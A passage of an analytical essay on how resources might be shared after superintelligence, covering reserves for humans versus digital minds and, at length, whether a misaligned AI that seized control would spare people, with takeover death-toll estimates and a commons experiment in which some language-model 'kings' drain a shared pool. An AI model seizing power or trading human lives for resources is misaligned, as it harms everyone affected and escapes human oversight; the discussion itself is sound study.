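This second argument does little for C, who has no project and couldn't join a fight. A and B could remove their motive to fight by promising each other half. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, partly answers this. If Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes instead of Bob's, she can't offer Carol a moral reason that Bob couldn't also offer, so counting everyone is the obvious point of agreement. But Alice and Bob need to agree with Carol only if her support matters to them, so C has to rely on the argument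 from fairness.

Being counted doesn't guarantee C a share either. In the 2004 proposal, strong and settled wishes count for more than weak ones, so a firm preference among 10 per cent of people might cancel a mild, confused one among 60 per cent. Arbital applies this to animals. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty should prevail, because few people would lose much if a superintelligence stopped them from hurting animals. The animals' own wishes don't count unless people decide to include them.

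Yudkowsky accepted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, but he refused to build in a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten. His safeguard was a "Last Judge" who could review the outcome and switch the AI off. He also guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights for itself. His caution makes sense for a detailed moral code that might bind people forever, but less so for a modest guaranteed minimum, which is harder to get badly wrong and matters most to people whom a majority would outvote.

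A floor could also protect the majority. Arbital describes a problem, which Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg, with a procedure in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else. The others value that outcome at −100, and value having one of their own as dictator at 1. Failure is then worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

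to them on average, so they would do better to hand over all resources in return for being left alone, which is worth 0. Rawls's complaint about threat advantage applies here with much higher stakes. If no dictator could push anyone below 0, failure would be worth 0.99 to the majority, and the threat would get the 1 per cent almost nothing.

### Compensation and cheap generosity

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) looked for aims that people of any politics should give more weight if superintelligence is coming. One is universal benefit, which means that everyone alive during the transition gets some share of the gains. Building a superintelligence could kill everyone, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she bears part of the risk, fairness requires that she get part of the benefit if things go well.

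This gives her a claim that doesn't depend on what she can produce or threaten, though the size of the claim is less clear. If the risk of death is 5 per cent, she breaks even on average when the benefit is worth one nineteenth of what she would lose by dying. If the risk is one in a million, almost any benefit is enough. Compensation for risk therefore supports giving her a share but doesn't establish a particular minimum, and the people running a very safe project could owe her very little.

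Bostrom and colleagues add an argument from insurance. Nobody knows for certain who will build the first superintelligence, and extra wealth has diminishing value, so rivals would gain by agreeing now that the winner will share. They also think most people would rather have power over their own life than a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives, which is a reason to spread power as well as money. But as with insurance against disability, A and B have no reason to cover an outsider like the girl. The argument from risk helps her more because it applies to bystanders.

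Their other main aim for allocation is "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. If satisfying a value takes only a minute fraction of all resources, and people object to it mainly because of the cost, a rich enough world should satisfy it. For example, they calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings.

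A weak concern can also start to affect decisions as wealth grows. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers who want cheap meat, but also cares slightly about animals. As the economy grows, cheap meat matters less to people who are already rich, so the planner will eventually discourage factory farming. The earlier formula for A's utility, log(1 + x), shows roughly when this happens. If C's weight is one millionth, C's first unit becomes worth more than A's next one once A has about a million units, but if C's weight is zero, this never happens.

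Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, avoiding a complete lack of altruism matters more than raising its average level. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the world's output could give everyone an excellent life. A guaranteed 0.1 per cent is better for the poor than an even chance of 10 per cent or nothing, even though the gamble would give them 50 times as much on average.

The planner example works only if the powerful run out of valuable things to buy for themselves. If A's utility is linear, that never happens, so C needs an explicit floor, even if it is tiny.

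### Three ways to divide the future

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, considered a future in which the best use of resources might not be to spend them on people at all. They assumed that a suitably designed AI could be conscious and have interests of its own. Some digital minds could then be "super-beneficiaries", which gain far more welfare from the same resources than people do. They might live on less, think thousands of times faster, or enjoy pleasures that don't fade with repetition. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, a designer could give them preferences that take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

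Large numbers of digital minds could have a similar effect. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for conflating these two cases, since a group can outweigh a person even if none of its members does. The difference is important for a minimum share because a million ordinary minds need a million shares, while one mind that gains a million times as much from each unit needs only one.

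Maximizing total welfare seems to require people to give up everything to digital minds, as it did with Nozick's utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and reserving 0.01 per cent for people. The table compares this split with giving everything to one group or the other, assuming that each unit of resources produces a million times as much welfare in digital minds as in people and that neither group has diminishing returns.

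| Policy | Total welfare, compared with the best policy | Human interests, compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for people | 0.0001% | 100% |
| Everything for digital minds | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01% reserved for people | 99.99% | "90+%" (Shulman and Bostrom's estimate) |

The 99.99 per cent figure is easy to check, because the reserve takes one ten-thousandth of the resources from the minds that produce nearly all the welfare. The 90 per cent figure depends on how quickly extra resources lose value for people. If every extra unit were worth as much to them as the last, a reserve of 0.01 per cent would be only 0.01 per cent as good for people as having everything.

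Shulman and Bostrom expect the future to be many orders of magnitude richer than the present. Suppose we measure human interests by how much better off people become than they are now. The reserve avoids making people worse off only if the future has at least 10,000 times the resources they have today. The next table shows what fraction of their possible gain they would get in richer futures, first with logarithmic utility and then with the steeper curve, on which doubling someone's resources cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter.

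| Future resources, as a multiple of what people have now | People's resources with the reserve, as a multiple of now | Fraction of possible gain, logarithmic | Fraction of possible gain, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 million | 100 | 33% | 99% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 67% | almost 100% |

With the steeper curve, the estimate of 90 per cent holds once the future is 100,000 times richer. With logarithmic utility, the future would have to be 10^40 times richer. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of stars humanity could reach at 10^18 to 10^20. Even if there were 10^20 and each provided a trillion times what people have now, logarithmic utility would give about 88 per cent. So Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is plausible for people who mainly want long, comfortable lives, and somewhat optimistic for people who keep finding uses for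 more resources. It leaves out anyone who cares about having more than others, or about humanity remaining in charge.

Despite this uncertainty, the reserve is a very good compromise. It gives digital minds 99.99 per cent instead of everything, and it could save humanity from extinction.

### When nobody knows which view is right

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that moral uncertainty is a reason to prefer the reserve. Suppose A gives equal weight to two views, that we should maximise total welfare and that we should protect human interests, and scores each policy from 0 to 1 on each view. Giving everything to either side scores about 0.5 on average, while the reserve scores 0.95 if we accept the 90 per cent estimate. The reserve is the best of the three policies if A's confidence in total welfare is between about 9 and 99.99 per cent.

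The result depends on treating the two views' scales as equally important. Suppose instead that giving everything to people counts as 1 on both views, and that giving everything to digital minds counts as a million on the total welfare view. Compared with giving digital minds everything, the reserve then loses 100 on that view and gains only 0.9 on the other, so it is better only if A's confidence in total welfare is below about 0.9 per cent. A view that A thinks is almost certainly wrong can therefore decide the matter because the stakes are so much higher on that view, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

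In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine that Jane wants to give away her fortune but can't decide between two moral theories. One favours deworming pills for children abroad and the other favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money according to her confidence in each theory, a rule they call Proportionality. If A is 10 per cent confident that people should have everything, Proportionality would reserve 10 per cent for them. That is a thousand times Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 0.01 per cent, which would correspond to a confidence of only one in 10,000.

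Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality can't be the whole answer. In one of their examples, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Someone has enough bricks to block only one shaft and is torn between the view that a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's and the view that it matters a quarter as much.

| Choice | Value if they matter equally | Value if a canary matters a quarter as much |
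|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Split the bricks | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the bricks follows Proportionality literally but kills every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest imagining that each theory has a representative who bargains with the others. If the disagreement point is the death of all the animals, Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the representatives' gains, would block neither shaft, because that gives 16 × 8 = 128 and protecting either group gives only 100.

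The representatives could make a similar bargain over the future. The representative for human interests might accept much less than 10 per cent in exchange for something else, since a tiny reserve could provide most of what people want. One possibility is a ban on creating digital minds that suffer terribly, which Shulman and Bostrom think both sides should support even if people have to give something up for it.

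This is the first bargain in which C does well without having any leverage. C has a representative in A's deliberations because A is uncertain whether C has a claim, and the more likely A thinks the claim is, the stronger the representative. If A, like Hume's masters, were certain that C had no claim, nobody in A's deliberations would bargain for C.

### Compromise among many owners

The bargains so far take place in one person's head, but Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers a compromise among a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can spend their galaxy's resources on simulations of themselves or on something they all value, such as happy civilisations. Each values a unit spent on their own simulations a thousand times as much as a unit spent on the shared good, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, they all simulate themselves.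 If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up 1 unit of value and gains 1,000, because they value what all million of them produce.

A floor for C could be such a good if each owner cares about C too little to pay for C's upkeep alone, but would gladly join an agreement under which everyone pays. A single ruler with the same values would give C nothing. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely, together with some way of making people contribute, such as taxation, because each owner would otherwise prefer to let the others pay.

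Forethought acknowledges that the argument may fail if people devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared goods, whatever those goods cost. It also acknowledges that large gains from cooperation don't guarantee a decent minimum. In another of its examples, 10 billion people share $100 trillion and value basic goods, simulations of themselves and a shared good. When they cooperate, spending on basic goods falls from $400 to $100 per person, because cooperation makes the shared good a better buy.

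C's position is worse, because C owns nothing and has no vote on what the shared good should be. If the owners all want to create as much welfare as possible, they will fund digital minds and leave C out. They would then have reached Shulman and Bostrom's second policy by agreement.

### Ten thousand claimants

Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 per cent is for all people together. If every agent had a claim to that much, 10,000 agents would exhaust the world's resources. If a digital mind and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than 10,000 of them after 14 days.

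Making each share smaller doesn't delay the problem for long. Dividing the reserve equally among the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 gives each person about one part in 76 trillion of all resources. If each digital mind could claim that much, and their number doubled daily, they would use up all resources on the 47th day. That is 33 days later than if each could claim an amount equal to the whole reserve, which is 7.6 billion times larger.

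The alternative is to fix the total and let each share shrink as claimants multiply. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal basic income would then fall below what a person needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs. Dividing the total according to how much each claimant benefits would be even worse for people, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might buy a digital mind a year. People could also make copies for profit. If a copy costs 1 unit a year to run and each claimant gets 5, copying remains profitable until the income falls to 1.

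The same arithmetic applies to epsilon-magnanimity. A rich world can easily satisfy one value that needs 0.01 per cent of its resources, but 10,000 such values would use up all of them.

### Limits, lineages and cut-off dates

One solution is to restrict copying. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would almost certainly limit reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. If that would be acceptable for people, a similar rule could be for digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it enough to live on first. If the minimum is 10 units, someone with 100 could make nine copies, give each its minimum, and keep 10, without anyone else having to contribute.

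Restricting self-copying limits a freedom that many people value, though the restriction applies equally to everyone who can copy themselves. It also needs enforcement everywhere, because a country that allowed unlimited copying could soon fill up with poor minds. Illegally made copies are a harder problem. They didn't choose to exist, so denying them the minimum would punish them for their creator's offence. The creator should pay for their minimum if possible, and otherwise the common reserve would have to, which is affordable only if such cases are rare.

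Shares could instead go to lineages rather than individuals. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this for voting, where a million copies could otherwise outvote everyone else. When a person creates a copy or has a child, the two would split the original vote, so each "clan" would keep the same influence. Dividing resources this way would remove any gain from copying, but it wouldn't preserve a guaranteed minimum. After 14 doublings, each copy would have less than one sixteen-thousandth of the original share. A newborn could starve because its ancestors had chosen to create too many descendants. The rule seems better suited to votes, since nobody needs a fixed amount of political influence to survive.

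A cut-off date would give shares only to people alive when superintelligence arrives. This keeps the number of claimants fixed and fits the argument from risk, because the builders endangered these people's lives. Yudkowsky's proposal also starts with the people now living. But a child born the next day needs food just as much and, by Steiner's reasoning, has an equal claim to natural resources. A cut-off can be justified for a bonus to people who bore the risk, but it is hard to defend for the minimum itself.

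The requirement to provide for new minds in advance is probably the best of these rules, because it still guarantees something to each individual. It could be combined with votes for each lineage and a bonus for people alive at the transition.

All of these rules would need enforcement. Shulman and Bostrom note that under some contract theories, people could claim a large share while they still have more power than digital minds. That claim would weaken as the digital minds gained power. As a safeguard, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and to design other minds that want the same. They compare the human beneficiaries to other minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

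Designing minds to consent in advance is troubling, since few people would accept parents engineering their children to be loyal. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a mild concern for people needn't conflict with its other aims. This is a reasonable defence if the new minds would also have good lives and a fair share of their own, but a poor one for engineering servants who were content with nothing. If digital minds came to control everything else, the reserve would last only as long as they wanted people to have it.

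## Would an AI that took control leave people any resources?

All these reserves depend on people choosing a rule before anyone builds a superintelligence, and on the AI later keeping to it. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might seize control without agreeing to anything. People would then be in C's position, with interests but nothing to offer or threaten with. Some writers think the AI would spare them anyway, because doing so would take so few of its resources.

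An AI that took control would seem to lose little by leaving Earth its sunlight. If it wanted as much energy as possible, it could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about one part in 2.2 billion, the share of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would refuse even though he would hardly notice the loss.

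Yudkowsky used the comparison only to argue that wealth alone gives nobody a reason to pay for something they don't want. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible purchases. Yudkowsky wasn't claiming that Arnault never does any good, and he granted that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one.

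*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that leaving a gap in the solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would take some effort. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so a gap would be hard to keep lined up with the planet. Their waste heat could also cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. But people could survive on much less than the light that now reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than one two-hundred-thousandth of that light. The supplement's reply is that most people don't spare the sugar it would take to keep the nearest anthill well fed.

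An AI that spared people might lose more through delay than through giving up sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it more likely that an AI would wreck the climate by industrialising as fast as it could. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow the AI down by something closer to a month than a year. The AI would permanently lose some resources by waiting, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands. But he estimated that killing people would gain the AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources in total.

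Soares had another reason to expect an indifferent AI to kill people. People who had built one superintelligence could build a second that might threaten the first, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using little energy compared with what the person's body needs.

An AI that doesn't care about people at all and has no other reason to spare them wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of resources to do so. Christiano and Soares disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to care so little.

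### A millionth for the weak

Christiano used "kindness" to mean the fraction of its resources that an agent would spend helping existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks human kindness is well above a millionth. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is $100 million a year and a trillionth is $100. Humanity would clearly pay more than $100 a year to preserve the environment, help aliens or avoid killing strangers. Christiano thinks it would pay that much even to respect gods that most people doubt exist.

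Christiano took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. A trillionth is a million times less than the human level, and humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed. He thought such confidence was unwarranted because evolution and training both seem to produce a messy collection of preferences. The messier the collection, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of it is kind. There would also be little pressure to remove a trillionth, since it is too small to be much of a handicap.

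One objection to expecting kindness from an AI is that people may be assuming that other minds share a human quirk, as they would be if they reasoned that AIs will probably like art because humans do. Christiano replied that kindness is different because any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would spare it, so people aren't asking the question because they happen to be kind.

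Yudkowsky had argued that human kindness depends on many accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand each other. An AI would be very unlikely to go through the same accidents. Christiano thought the length of the list weakened this argument. A single rare cause could make humans exceptional, but if ten causes each add a little kindness, other minds probably have ten different causes of their own. AI systems, for instance, learn to imitate human writing, and their training rewards them for pleasing people.

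Christiano took more seriously the argument that continued training could eventually remove an AI's kindness. Evolution shaped human values while our ancestors weren't very intelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thinks the AI would lose its kindness only if kindness made it do worse in training.

A single example can't establish that kindness is common among intelligent minds, but it makes 90 per cent confidence that it is almost absent hard to defend. Christiano claimed little more than that. He thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, most likely through conflict between AIs. AIs as a group gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but an AI that gets a few days ahead of a rival might end up with a much larger share of everything.

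Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought there were many ways to satisfy the preferences of the weak, and that most wouldn't keep people alive and well. An AI could grant everyone's wishes within a small budget, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. He also questioned whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same supplement, adds that an AI could hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

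Soares also argued that the AI might spend the resources on something similar that it liked better. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. For this reason he doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He expected that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it about friendship and not simply give it what it wanted. The supplement similarly argues that even people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people.

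Christiano answered that most people who tried to help some creatures, and found that the creatures hated it, would try something else. Soares replied that creatures without consistent preferences might agree to each small step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

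Christiano seems right about survival, since an AI wouldn't need a theory of human values to know that people don't want to be murdered. Soares's worries are more convincing when applied to how people would live after an AI had spared them.

Oliver Habryka suspected that an AI's kindness might not survive long reflection. He argued that people in the past would have found it strange for a future civilisation to do nothing for the gods in the sky, but that civilisation might just have stopped thinking in terms of gods, without becoming callous. An AI might likewise conclude that "existing weak agents" was a confused category. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, took this to imply that humans who reflected long enough would also choose human extinction, which he found implausible.

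*Moral extension risk* describes a more specific version of this problem. A superintelligence that wanted to do good might think it could create successors whose lives were worth vastly more than ours, and regard any delay in creating them as a moral loss. This reasoning resembles the utilitarian case for giving C nothing, and it would apply even if the AI counted everyone's welfare equally.

### The price of an indivisible good

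Christiano defines an AI's kindness as the share of its resources it spends on the weak, so an AI with a kindness of one billionth spends a billionth of its resources on them. But an AI could instead care about people by giving their welfare a small positive weight, which can still lead to a zero share. The problem is worse for survival, which is hard to divide. If people need a month's delay to live, an AI willing to wait only two weeks saves no one.

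The AI spares people only if

weight on people × value of their survival > cost to its other goals,

and only if nothing else would satisfy its concern for people better. Suppose that the value of everyone's survival is a trillion and the AI's weight on people is one in a billion. Sparing them then adds 1,000 to its score. If the cost is 900, everyone lives, and if it is 1,100, everyone dies.

Soares's point about fish concerns the other condition. Suppose the AI could use the same resources to create redesigned people whom it liked better.

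| What the AI does | Gain from its concern for people | Cost to its other goals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps existing people alive | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Replaces them with redesigned people | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |

The AI would gain overall by keeping existing people alive, but it replaces them because it gains more that way. It would keep them and also create the redesigned humans only if existing people were still worth more than 900 to it once it had the redesigned ones. That would be true of an AI that cared about particular individuals, but probably not of one that just wanted humans of some kind to exist. So it matters that Christiano's definition refers to weak agents who already exist.

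A commenter on a later essay by Greenblatt thought it was a fallacy to infer a slight share of resources from "slight caring". Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just eats peaches, rather than making apples 1 per cent of their fruit. If saving Earth means giving up a billionth of the resources an AI could reach, that could be an entire galaxy, and an AI that cares slightly about people may care more about the galaxy.

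Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, because even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

Each of them is right about a different kind of AI. If an AI's utility is logarithmic in resources, losing a billionth of them lowers its utility by the same amount whether it owns one planet or a billion galaxies. If its utility is linear, the loss grows with the total it could have had. Another of Greenblatt's readers imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose as many points by killing all 8 billion people as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it wouldn't kill them just to use the Sun.

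This reader also expected the AI to slow its expansion for people's sake, but that depends on how much it would lose by waiting. If it could reach 10^20 stars, the upper estimate from Bostrom and colleagues, and the delay lost it a billionth of them, it would lose 100 billion stars. That is more than 12,000 times what it would give up to avoid killing everyone, so it wouldn't wait. It would spare people only if doing so meant losing less than about one ten-trillionth of what it could reach.

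### From slight concern to a death toll

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50 per cent of people will die on average, and the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent. He defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power without buying it through deals that they largely keep. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone completely different, or scans their brains and runs them as software against their wishes. Extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

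Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take even less, and keeping them only as software might take about a trillionth. Human survival therefore doesn't depend entirely on whether an AI would preserve Earth, since an AI that wouldn't might still give up the smaller share needed for shelters.

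He started with deaths from industrial expansion. He gave an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or other agents might reward it for sparing them, including through acausal trade. (*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* makes a related argument, that even a misaligned AI could spare people because it might one day meet aliens or other observers.)

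A small motivation might not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or be racing against rivals. It might also never get around to such a tiny priority, as often happens in human organisations. Greenblatt put the chance of such problems at 20 per cent, which gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that small motivations exist and suffice. He raised this a little because the AI might care much more than that, which he thought 30 per cent likely, or might not want to expand quickly. That left a 25 per cent chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

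He then added two other causes of death.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expected about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average is

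0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance of slight caring, for which Greenblatt gave little argument. He called the notes low-effort and very speculative, and wrote that he had run out of time to discuss the reasons for slight caring in detail. The reader who imagined the AI with 1,000 points per star accepted the argument's basic structure but put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, with Greenblatt's other figure unchanged, small motivations would be enough only 12 per cent of the time, and most takeovers would end with nearly everyone dead.

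Competition could also erode any concern for people that the first AIs had. If AIs keep building successors, those that seize resources most effectively will spread, and caring about people doesn't help with that. A common reply is that an AI can compete ruthlessly and act on its other values after it wins. That would let even a tiny concern for people survive, but it wouldn't help those who die during the contest.

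A 2026 reply to Greenblatt puts expected deaths in a takeover at around 89 per cent of people. It argues that either very few people or almost everyone would die. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low, and deaths can rise very suddenly once they fail. The reply compares this with air accidents, most of which kill either nobody or everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill about half. It also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh its choices by how many galaxies it would lose, since current models often seem to defy people when they lapse into a delusional or malicious persona.

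The author's probabilities cover all futures, including those without a takeover. They are 29 per cent for extinction or a few survivors in something like a zoo, 8 per cent for a death toll between 1 and 99 per cent, and 63 per cent for a lower one. The 89 per cent figure follows if none of the 63 per cent involves a takeover and the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.89.

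But the dispute is about whether an AI might take over and leave people alive. If takeovers accounted for 10 of those 63 percentage points, the figure would fall to 70 per cent. The argument about people fighting back is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would kill a moderate fraction of humanity. It doesn't show that extinction is more likely than few or no deaths, because an AI strong enough to take control with little resistance might not need to kill anyone. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, though other readers objected that coup leaders usually want a population to rule.

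### A ruler that needs its subjects

Economists have often asked why powerful rulers leave their subjects anything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies their answers to a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. In the model, the AI wants zinc, which people own and produce, and it can either buy or steal it. Thompson makes people weaker in each successive version of the model.

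In the first version, a government can punish theft. If people would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it steal the zinc, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. In the second version, the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. People can move to a rival's territory if the AI takes everything they produce, so it takes only part.

People then lose the option of leaving. The AI still has a reason to let them keep enough to go on producing, just as a ruler may collect more over time from taxes than from plunder. For example, suppose that taking everything would bring in 100 units this year but only 10 in each later year, because people would stop making what they expect to lose. Taxing them brings in 60 every year. If d is the present value to the AI of one unit next year, taxing is at least as good when

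d × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 60,

which means that d must be at least 0.44. Thompson thinks an AI would easily be this patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

Finally, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and offering to produce more if the AI pays in advance. If the deal is worth 50 to the AI when the zinc arrives, and ignoring people is worth 30 now, the deal is at least as good for the AI when d is 0.6 or more.

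Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. But his model also assumes that people produce something the AI wants and can't get more easily without them, so even in the worst case they can gain leverage by refusing to work. Suppose instead that they produce nothing it wants, but their land and sunlight are worth 100. The AI then gains nothing by taxing them, or by robbing them again after the first year. The condition becomes d × 100 ≥ 100, which is false whenever d is below 1, so even a very patient AI takes everything.

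Thompson notes that an AI that enslaved humanity would provide food, healthcare and education if this raised output. Under the model, though, it would have no such reason to feed someone who couldn't work.

Thompson appeals to comparative advantage to explain why the AI would want human products. Even if the AI makes zinc faster than people do, it may do better to leave zinc to them and work on harder problems. Yudkowsky illustrated this principle with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both save time, with Freedonia working 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

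Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes Sylvania's workers will go on existing, and doesn't show that their labour is worth more to Freedonia than the land they live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. Europeans in the Americas sometimes found it more profitable to take the inhabitants' land than to trade with them, which is one of the cases Hume had in mind.

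Thompson's model is therefore most useful while AIs still need people to run mines, factories and power stations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that sometimes fail and need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore systems that behave well, good behaviour helps those systems survive. This incentive weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves or become too numerous for people to look after.

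A recent experiment suggests that language models aren't always as patient as Thompson's ruler. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. In each round, a copy earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained. In one version, three copies were peasants who could each take up to $30, and the fourth was a king who chose last and could take everything left.

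| Model | Average fraction of the remaining pool taken by the king | Average rounds before collapse (maximum 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 12.0 |
| o3 | 42% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 1.0 |

When all four copies had equal power, five of these six models kept the pool going for 12 rounds in every run.

Selfishness alone can't explain the early collapses. The kings that emptied the pool at once were also short-sighted, since they could have earned more by waiting. If the peasants take nothing, a king who takes the whole $120 in the first round earns 40 and then gets nothing. A king who takes $60, which the pool replaces, earns 35 in every round and can still empty the pool in the last one. In the runs of GPT-4o and o3 that lasted to the end, the king took very little at first and a large share in the final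 round. These kings seem to have held back only while there were later rounds to protect, as Thompson's model would predict.

These results are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Borah ran each version only five times per model, and the peasants had some power because they could take money before the king did. But the results count against assuming that a powerful AI would behave like a rational autocrat.

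### Surviving without a fair share

An AI could spare everyone's life and still keep nearly all resources. Greenblatt's reader added that the imaginary AI gains 10 points from whatever people would do with a star, and 1,000 if it uses the star for its own purposes. It values people's projects, but it would lose 990 points for each star it gave them, so it never gives them one. It might protect their lives for ever and leave them only what they need to live.

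*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this kind of outcome as likely if AI development continues on its present course. People would live comfortably on a tiny share of resources, and AIs would keep almost all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. The essay argues that people needn't suffer as farm animals do, because farmers mistreat animals to get something from them, and a mature superintelligence wouldn't need anything from people. It would only have to care about them slightly, perhaps as much as most people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. On this view, people are protected from exploitation because they have nothing to offer, whereas in Thompson's model they stay alive because they have something to offer, which also exposes them to taxation or slavery.

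One commenter thought this outcome was very fragile, because people would die if the AI valued them slightly less and would share real power if it valued them slightly more. That doesn't follow if the AI values people's lives and their projects separately. The AI in the example could care a thousand times more about not killing people and still not give them a single star.

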